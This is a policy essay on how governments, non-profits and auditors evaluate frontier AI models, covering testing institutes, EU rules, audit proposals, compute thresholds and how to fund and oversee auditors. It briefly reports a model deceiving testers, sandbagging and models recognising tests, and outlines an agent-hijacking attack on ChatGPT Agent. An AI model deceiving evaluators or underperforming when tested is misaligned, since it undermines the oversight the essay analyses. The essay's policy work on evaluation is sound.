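Faults caught before they cause an accident rarely enter the public record. On a test flight in March 2016, a badly designed switch cut off the fuel to one of a MAX's engines. The aircraft landed safely, and Boeing eventually fixed the switch despite some managers' reluctance. The public knows about this only because two later crashes led Congress to question the people involved. Boeing's representatives may have caught many other faults that never became public.

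The investigators also have leanings. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and a committee that wants to change the law has reason to stress faults that a law could fix. The FAA and Boeing had reason to stress the pilots' mistakes, and they did so after the first crash.

A single accident can still disprove a general claim. In the MAX case, several of the company's representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test and did not tell the regulator, so representatives cannot be assumed to report everything important whether or not a rule requires it. The PIP case showed that a factory with approved procedures may not be following them. Neither case shows how often such things happen. To find out, an agency could pick some approvals at random, including ones where nothing has gone wrong, and examine the emails, test results and invoices behind them as thoroughly as Congress examined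 the MAX.

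## Who evaluates frontier AI models for governments today

No agency in the United States, Britain or the EU has to approve a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, before the developer releases it. By contrast, the FAA must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an American airline can fly it. Governments want to know whether a frontier model could, for example, help an amateur make a nerve agent or break into a power company's computers. They find out through model evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Civil servants run some of these tests. Outside experts, non-profit groups and the developers run the rest, mostly under voluntary arrangements no more than about three years old.

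### Government testers in London and Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to having enough experts of its own. It opened in November 2023 inside the government's technology department, and by 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff. Its job advertisements that year offered between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, more than half was an allowance for technical skills, added to an ordinary civil-service salary. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Leading AI companies pay far more, so some staff will probably move to the companies whose models they have tested, as patent examiners move to the law firms whose applications they handled.

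The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers grant access by agreement, and a company that disliked the institute's findings could refuse next time.

Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It too depends on voluntary agreements, and it has a much smaller budget.

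Both teams have found problems that a developer missed. In September 2025 OpenAI described their tests of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The American team found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British team tested the safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given the British team unusually deep access, including versions of the model without the usual refusals.

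The American team may now be less able to do such work. ABC News reported in November 2026 that people had left the centre and that it had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

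The centre has also moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. The effect depends on how the White House treats unwelcome results, which outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing.

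### A public benchmark and a secret one

The centre borrows expertise too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre under a joint research agreement. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied most of the capacity to build the test. The test has 600 questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

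Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers did not find that refusals became more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, though they had expected to.

These results are better evidence of the models' knowledge and caution than of the danger they pose. Scale wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, but measuring that directly requires comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. A model that gets two-thirds of the questions right might still fail at the step where a beginner usually gets stuck.

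Scale also has interests of its own. It sells data and testing services to AI developers, and in June 2025, four months after the partnership began, Meta bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in it. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, and that governments need private tests because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones. So it matters who can see the questions, and a company partly owned by a developer is an awkward place to keep them, even if nobody misuses them.

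The US government relies on its own intelligence staff to evaluate models' hacking skills. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. It gives NIST's director only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI.

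The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not release the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a good case for hiding the test questions, since developers could otherwise train models to pass, but it is harder to see why the scheme's rules need to be secret.

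The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is well placed to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and Defense Department contracts that restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision.

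No developer pays these centres, so they would have little reason to please one. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, does pay them, so they would be better placed to correct the NSA's technical errors than to resist pressure from the department to reach a particular answer.

### The EU's outside experts

The EU has far stronger legal powers and expects to borrow much of the expertise it needs to use them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

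A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Commission. Members must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. These rules are stricter than those for JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's technical standards. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the Union, it can send the Commission a formal warning (a "qualified alert"). The Commission doesn't have to agree, but the alert gives it grounds to investigate.

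Thirteen other outside experts, many of them academics, drafted the code of practice that tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. They served as its chairs and vice-chairs and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about nine months after drafting began, which was much faster than the Act's first harmonised standard. Agreement was easier because the code is less detailed than the standard and nobody has to sign it. The chairs also controlled the text and could settle disputes themselves, which a consensus committee can't do.

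Companies didn't control the text, but they tried to influence it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that AI developers got dedicated workshops with the chairs while most other participants had fewer chances to be heard. The chairs had reason to listen to the developers, who knew which tests were practical and could refuse to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

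That chapter calls for signatories to have outside evaluators test models that could pose serious risks. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exemption is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

### METR, Apollo Research and the terms they work on

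Most outside assessors are small and new. Two of the best known are METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for signs that models deceive their users.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how assessors of frontier AI models worked as of December 2025. Most had the same access to a model as any paying customer. They could send it questions and read the answers, but couldn't examine its internal workings or the company's records. A few saw models before release. Some government institutes could also read a model's written reasoning or internal company documents.

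Developers take part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that differ from one assessor to the next. They can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone outside sees the result. Some developers publish safety reports that mention outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues also note that most assessments examine a system at a single point in time, and that companies often update their systems without inviting the assessor back.

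METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and free computing time. It therefore has no fees to lose if its findings displease a company, but it could still lose access. An assessor that can't see the next model before release has little to offer, even if donors cover all its costs.

For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI shared the model's reasoning with METR and answered questions about its training, which helped METR judge whether its test results were reliable. Because METR had seen confidential information, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and said its other reports had not required such approval. A developer may need to check a report for trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether it removed anything else.

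Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily in the tests. Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model in May 2025, and said it had largely fixed the problem. This is good evidence that an assessor can speak frankly to a client and stay in business. It is little help in estimating how often assessors' warnings go unpublished, because only the developer and the assessor would know about those.

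Assessors have occasionally examined a developer's reasoning as well as its model. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR read the unredacted version and agreed with the conclusion, but criticised some of the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. A competitor has the skill to find faults and no wish to flatter, but it may want to make its rival look bad, and each company knows that the other can retaliate.

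### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to go much further. They call for frontier AI audits, in which outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices on safety and security. An audit would cover the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with models it hasn't released. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

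| Level | What an audit at this level involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns particular systems | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company's risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
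| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report has been counted among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Even a good audit at that level could miss a developer that hides evidence the way the implant maker PIP did. The obstacles to reaching the top levels are partly technical. For example, an auditor would need a reliable way to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use, and that the developer hasn't left any computers out of its records. Companies would also have to let outsiders see far more than they do now.

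The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor examined a company, not how safe the company is. A developer with a bad report at AAL-2 could be more or less dangerous than one with a good report at AAL-1, but a customer who sees only the number might mistake it for a safety grade.

Brundage and colleagues think private organisations should do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to retain experts and keep up with the technology. They also see a danger in letting one institution control all oversight. Under their proposal, governments would license the auditors and punish negligent ones, through a body like the one that inspects the accountants of American public companies. The paper recommends that audit staff wait before moving to or from a developer, and that auditors disclose their financial ties. It also calls for urgent work on how to pay auditors without relying on the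 companies they audit.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that might do the audits or help set the rules for them, so they would gain from a larger market. Their account of current practice still deserves some trust, because it is unflattering to their field.

### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure that it does. The law mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the thresholds in that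 framework, so the auditor is largely checking whether the company has followed its own rules.

The auditor must be an independent third party with proven technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI has almost none yet, so an auditor will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a proper audit. Levi and colleagues describe no limit on how long an auditor may serve one client or what other services it may sell that client. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

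Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, with revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

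A discussion draft in Congress would require much more of auditors. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would license "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit a detailed plan for its tests. A licensed organization would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. Developers would have to give licensed organizations unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

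Unlike the auditor in Illinois, it would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate as well as whether the developer follows them. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That goal is sensible but hard to audit, because two honest auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of an epidemic against faster medical research.

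The licences would come from the director of the same government centre that lacked a permanent head in November 2026. To grant one, the director would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was good enough, which takes about as much expertise as writing the plan. The draft allows for panels of outside experts to help the director decide which outside applicants to license.

Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It draws on the broader draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors want uniform national rules, including independent audits, to avoid what *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) calls a patchwork of state regulations. A federal law could therefore replace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone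 has carried out an audit, depending on the law's final wording.

The White House has meanwhile relied on promises from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported the dates that followed in December. By December 31, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have independent board members meet to review its compliance.

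The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards for their controls. The audits themselves have no set date, and the promises are voluntary. ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them.

| | Illinois law | Federal draft of June 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer |
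| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for an audit |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law and internal controls | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | Not fixed in the December timetable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency rules | None |

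### A compute threshold that leading models can miss

The laws in Illinois, California and New York define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, and the federal draft uses the same threshold. In a December 2026 statement, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates of Anthropic's computation had typically been too high, so a regulator couldn't safely rely on them either.

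The threshold therefore excludes some leading models, but the rules may still cover the companies that make them. In the federal draft, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has enough revenue and has ever trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. Its duty to hire an auditor then covers the whole company. The Illinois audit also applies to developers rather than individual models. Kaplan wrote that "most" of the 2026 models fell below the threshold, but a single model above it could be enough to keep a company covered.

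The duties attached to individual models have a bigger gap. In Illinois, for instance, a developer must publish a report on its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it releases a new frontier model. A more capable model trained with less computation than the threshold wouldn't count as a frontier model, so its developer could leave out the report. A company that never trained a model above the computation threshold would also avoid the audit, however capable its models were.

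The gap will widen as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Two years from now, a developer could then match a model that just reached the threshold this year using about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the threshold.

Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can calculate it before a model is finished, without anyone testing the model. Measuring ability directly makes more sense but requires expertise that governments lack. The NSA's benchmark measures ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its threshold is secret. The EU combines the two approaches. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add a model that used fewer if it is just as capable, including after a warning from the scientific panel. The federal draft would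 keep the fixed number but have the government centre recommend updates every year, starting by January 2028.

### What developers report about themselves

Most of what governments know about frontier models still comes from the developers. The largest developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. They also publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring parts of this practice.

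Developers have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Sixteen companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

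Those scores measure disclosure, and a company might protect its models well without describing how. Saying little about security can be prudent. But a government that relies on promises sees only what companies disclose, so it can't easily tell whether an undocumented promise has been kept.

The timing of safety reports is easier to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, after critics had pointed out that it was missing. Google said the release was experimental, but millions of people could already use the model, and the report came too late to help anyone decide whether to release it.

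The frameworks also omit some risks. Brundage and colleagues compared them with four groups of risk and found that companies' policies fully covered information security, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence. The California and New York laws had similar gaps and left out social harms altogether. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework will miss whatever the framework omits.

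Developers can also change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. A developer that weakened its framework could then pass its next audit against the weaker version, but outsiders could read the published justification and object.

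## What each way of borrowing implies for evaluating frontier models

People who evaluate frontier models have the same reasons as other assessors to please a client or a future employer, so much of the older evidence applies to them. But the work is different, and some safeguards that suit inspections of chimneys or medical devices would fail for models.

### How a model differs from a chimney or a device file

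Gujarat's pollution board had dozens of audit firms for several hundred plants. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had just a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. With so few developers and assessors, the same people deal with each other repeatedly, and a regulator can't easily dismiss an assessor who does bad work.

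Methods for evaluating frontier models are also unsettled. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a more skilful tester might have got the model to show it. Two honest assessors can therefore disagree, and no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough to resolve the disagreement.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the things that can invalidate an evaluation. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently during tests, using much simpler software that defeated the regulator's repeat tests as well.

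Much of the evidence is secret. An assessor may need access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. Even the results can be dangerous if they show how to get past the safeguards. Export controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing some of this material, which would shrink an already small pool of assessors.

Frontier models also come out quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Companies that submitted medical devices to the FDA in 2025 waited an average of about 141 days for a decision. At Google's pace, a developer would release about eleven more models during a review that long.

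Not every new model would need a full review. Neon, for example, scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index. But a small average gain can hide a large gain in one area, such as virology, and several small gains can add up. There is still no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

Governments need people for four tasks, and no single way of borrowing expertise suits all four. The tasks are setting the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, running tests, judging a developer's argument that a model is safe enough, and checking what happens inside the company.

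### Advisory committees for thresholds and hard arguments

An advisory committee is well suited to deciding how much help a model may give a would-be poisoner before its developer must restrict it, because the answer depends partly on how much risk people should accept and doesn't need revisiting for every release. A committee can also examine the hardest safety arguments, where discussion may reveal a flaw that each member would have missed alone. A committee is poorly suited to running tests, which take weeks of hands-on work.

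The most likely problem is a panel that lacks either expertise or independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, and former employees of a privately held company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Excluding all these shareholders could deprive the panel of expertise, as happened to the FDA's panels after 2007.

The FDA's voting records suggest a narrower rule, because the members who leaned towards a company were those with ties only to that company. If someone's only tie is to the developer under review, an agency could let them speak as a guest but not vote. Someone who owns shares only in a rival should probably not vote either.

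No rule on financial conflicts would have protected the American vaccine committee from the politician who appointed its members. An agency that relies on a committee also needs knowledgeable staff of its own, or it will in practice leave the decision to its advisers.

### Detailees for running tests and teaching the staff

A government institute can borrow a virologist or a network-security specialist for a year to design tests, run them and help interpret the results. The permanent staff may retain some of the specialist's knowledge afterwards, as staff at the National Science Foundation did.

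The most likely problem is that detailees will be lenient towards companies that might later hire them. In most industries an official can hope for work at many firms, but many of the best-paid jobs in frontier AI are at the few companies whose models the detailee would be testing. Keeping detailees away from their current employer's business wouldn't stop them from favouring other possible employers, as American patent examiners did.

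There is less evidence for safeguards here than for the other ways of borrowing. The obvious safeguard is a compulsory wait before joining a developer, but none of the studies of officials' careers tested it on detailees, and it would put off some good candidates. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent company employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties. Pairing each detailee with a permanent employee, as the National Science Foundation does, at least means somebody else has seen the same results.

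### Third-party assessors for tests and company records

Third-party assessors can run tests and examine a company's records, but governments may want to do some of this work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, to find out which parts those might be. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and hard to predict, companies' claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Private auditors tended to do more where there were many products to check and the tests were standard.

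Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, test for the most serious risks themselves, especially when testers need to see inside the model. Private auditors under public supervision could check security and management, and run standard tests that require only the access an ordinary customer has.

The division is sensible, but the study describes how governments have shared out the work and does not measure the quality of the audits. For example, it counts aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's own employees approved most of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

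When the developer hires the assessor, the most likely problem is a false pass, which a narrow assignment can produce even if nobody is dishonest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to leave out a major risk, and customers might still take a favourable report as clearing the whole system. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications.

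The best-tested safeguard is the package from Gujarat, which cut false passes by about 80 percent. But it dealt with measurements, and an auditor inside a company also has to find what the company hasn't disclosed. The breast-implant maker PIP got away with its fraud partly because its assessor never looked at its silicone purchases. An AI developer's records of computing use could similarly reveal a model it hadn't disclosed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest sampling internal logs at random and drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

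### Standards bodies for methods, with the limits set elsewhere

Test results are hard to compare unless assessors agree on procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task and which tools it may use. Standards committees are good at setting procedures like these but too slow to set danger thresholds. The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act took almost three and a half years to gain legal effect.

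Assessors have started to write some rules themselves. METR, the research organisation RAND and six other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, rules out payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest. A small group of assessors can agree faster than a committee that includes every developer. But it can't make developers accept its terms, and it may prefer terms that suit its own members.

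The most likely problems with a full consensus committee are delay and weak requirements. Neutral chairs who can settle disputes are a promising remedy, judging by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though that is a single case. The agency can also keep numerical limits out of the standard so that it can change them without waiting for the committee.

### Self-certification for routine updates

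Developers will still do most of the testing, because they have the model first and no outsider can examine every small update. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine a company's management in depth once or twice a year and review major releases as they happen, and automated monitoring would track changes in between. Self-certification suits the small updates and the earliest tests.

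A company can also have internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that audits of a model show its dangerous abilities most directly, while audits of a company's systems and management cover more and stay useful for longer. Internal auditors may see things that the company won't show outsiders, but they depend on it too much to reassure anyone else.

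The most likely problem is that developers will report flattering results or withhold unwelcome ones. No rule required Boeing's representatives to report the worrying simulator test, and they didn't. A government could require developers to report any result above a set threshold. It could also ask for the results managers used to decide whether to release a model, which may give a truer picture than figures prepared for the government, as German banks' interest rates did.

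Independent tests of the product in use, like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, have the best record of any safeguard. Testers could examine a model through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify. This is cheap and requires no special access, but it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### A scheme in numbers

Suppose six developers each make four major releases a year, and all 24 releases get an outside assessment. A public body assigns the assessors at random and pays them a fixed fee from a common pool. A government institute then repeats 20 percent of the assessments, about five a year. If each repeat takes 24 person-weeks (six people for four weeks, say), the five take 120 person-weeks, or about 2.6 full-time staff working 46 weeks a year.

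The estimate of 2.6 staff covers only testing, not managers, security staff or the engineers who run the computers. Three people are also unlikely to know enough between them about biology, hacking and machine learning, so the institute would need a larger team or part-time specialists.

The amount of work an assessment takes depends heavily on its depth. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If twelve auditors spent four weeks on each of four threats, an assessment would take 192 person-weeks.

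| Change to the scheme | Institute's assessments a year | Full-time testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.6 |
| The institute repeats half of the assessments | 12 | 6.3 |
| Each developer makes 12 major releases a year | 14 | 7.3 |
| All six developers match Google's autumn pace, and every release counts as major | 36 | 19 |
| Each assessment takes 192 person-weeks | 5 | 21 |
| Each takes 192 person-weeks, and the institute does all 24 itself | 24 | 100 |

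The institute can afford five repeats a year but would learn little from them. Suppose that one assessment in ten is a false pass, and that a repeat catches a false pass four times out of five. The institute would then find no false passes in about two years out of three (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66). Five repeats may deter an assessor who has a lot to lose, but they are too few to measure how reliable assessors are. To measure that, the institute could train a hidden fault into a model, give the model to every assessor and count how many find it, much as American investigators submitted imaginary appliances to Energy Star.

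The scheme is weaker with only three assessors. Each would do eight assessments a year, and suspending one would leave the other two with twelve each, so the institute would hesitate to suspend anybody. In the earlier example of an assessor who seldom loses work over an adverse report, a 2.5 percent chance of detection was enough to deter the assessor when the penalty was 200. If the worst realistic penalty is a reprimand worth 10, the chance has to be 50 percent, and this scheme provides only 16 percent (0.2 × 0.8).

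Random assignment also does less to keep assessors and developers apart when there are only three assessors. Over four releases, a developer has an 80 percent chance of meeting any particular assessor at least once, so the two sides would soon know each other well.

Paying assessors from a pool also prevents any one developer from withdrawing a large share of an assessor's income. Auditors of company accounts are commonly limited to getting 10 or 15 percent of their fees from one client. An assessor paid directly by only six developers, in equal shares, would get 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

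All of this assumes that a repeat test is comparable with the original. In Gujarat, a second team sampled the same chimney about ten days later. A developer might update its model in that time, and a more skilled second team might get more out of an unchanged model. If honest teams reached different verdicts three times in ten, the institute would see one or two such disagreements a year, and it couldn't fairly punish anyone for them.

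To make the tests comparable, the developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the version the assessor tested, and the assessor would have to hand over its test programs and logs. The institute could rerun the original tests to check whether the assessor had reported them truthfully. It would also need to run new ones, because a model that recognised a test the first time would probably do so again.

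### Who should pay

Philanthropies and developers currently fund most outside assessment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Stein and colleagues favour a mixture of public money and industry fees. Brundage and colleagues discuss several other payers, including insurers and large customers, but don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Illinois law and the White House accord still leave developers to hire their own auditors.

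Insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they lose only up to the policy limit, so an insurer liable for at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. An insurer that excludes AI risks has no reason to pay for an assessment.

Customers similarly care less about risks to other people. A bank that buys access to a model wants to know whether the model makes mistakes or leaks data, and is much less interested in whether it could help a stranger make a nerve agent. Customers and insurers could still push developers towards outside oversight if governments don't require it, as The Decoder notes in its report on AVERI, the institute that led the frontier auditing proposal. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees.

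A common pool is the only one of these options that a field trial has tested for auditors, but Duflo and colleagues combined it with other changes and couldn't isolate its effect. Developers who could cut their contributions after a bad report would have much the same power over auditors as a client has, so a compulsory levy would be safer than a voluntary fund.

Cost is a weak objection to assessing the largest developers. In the basic scheme, the 24 original assessments take 576 person-weeks, or about 12.5 full-time testers. If each tester costs $500,000 a year with overheads (another invented figure), the total is roughly $6 million, or $1 million per developer. At 192 person-weeks per assessment, it would be about $50 million, or $8 million per developer, before the cost of computing. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller firms, but that is a better argument for a levy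 proportional to revenue than for having no audits.

A fund that rival companies run together could also raise antitrust problems. Sharing the cost of a laboratory is easier to defend than jointly deciding who may test models or agreeing to delay releases. The legal risk should be lower if a statute sets the levy and a public body chooses the assessors.

Security is harder to manage. An assessor who works for several developers may carry secrets from one to another, and each repeat test exposes the model to more people. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" see confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it. Assessors could also work on the developer's premises, or test models in a sealed computing environment that protects both sides' secrets. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have helped test such an environment,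 but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### Who should oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would accredit auditors, have other auditors repeat some of their work, and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The government would have the final say over the body's standards, but the body could pay its staff more than the civil service does.

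The accounting board would be an incomplete example to follow, because the law that created it let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress didn't require it. An overseer can make a false pass more likely to be discovered and more damaging to the auditor, but clients can still dismiss an honest auditor unless the overseer also assigns auditors to them.

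A government can also misuse an overseer for political ends. If it controls accreditation, it could threaten auditors who criticise a favoured company, or press them to find fault with a company that has criticised the government. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove the overseer's board members, and that its money come from varied sources. This arrangement would probably be slow to set up, and a government that regards frontier AI as a matter of national security may not let others help choose who inspects its companies. Assigning auditors by public random draw offers some protection without a treaty, because officials can't then quietly send a hostile auditor to a particular company.

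Auditors may need protection from developers as well. A small auditor could turn down the riskiest work for fear that a company would sue over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, with conditions to ensure somebody remains liable for any harm.

### The case for in-house ability, and its limits

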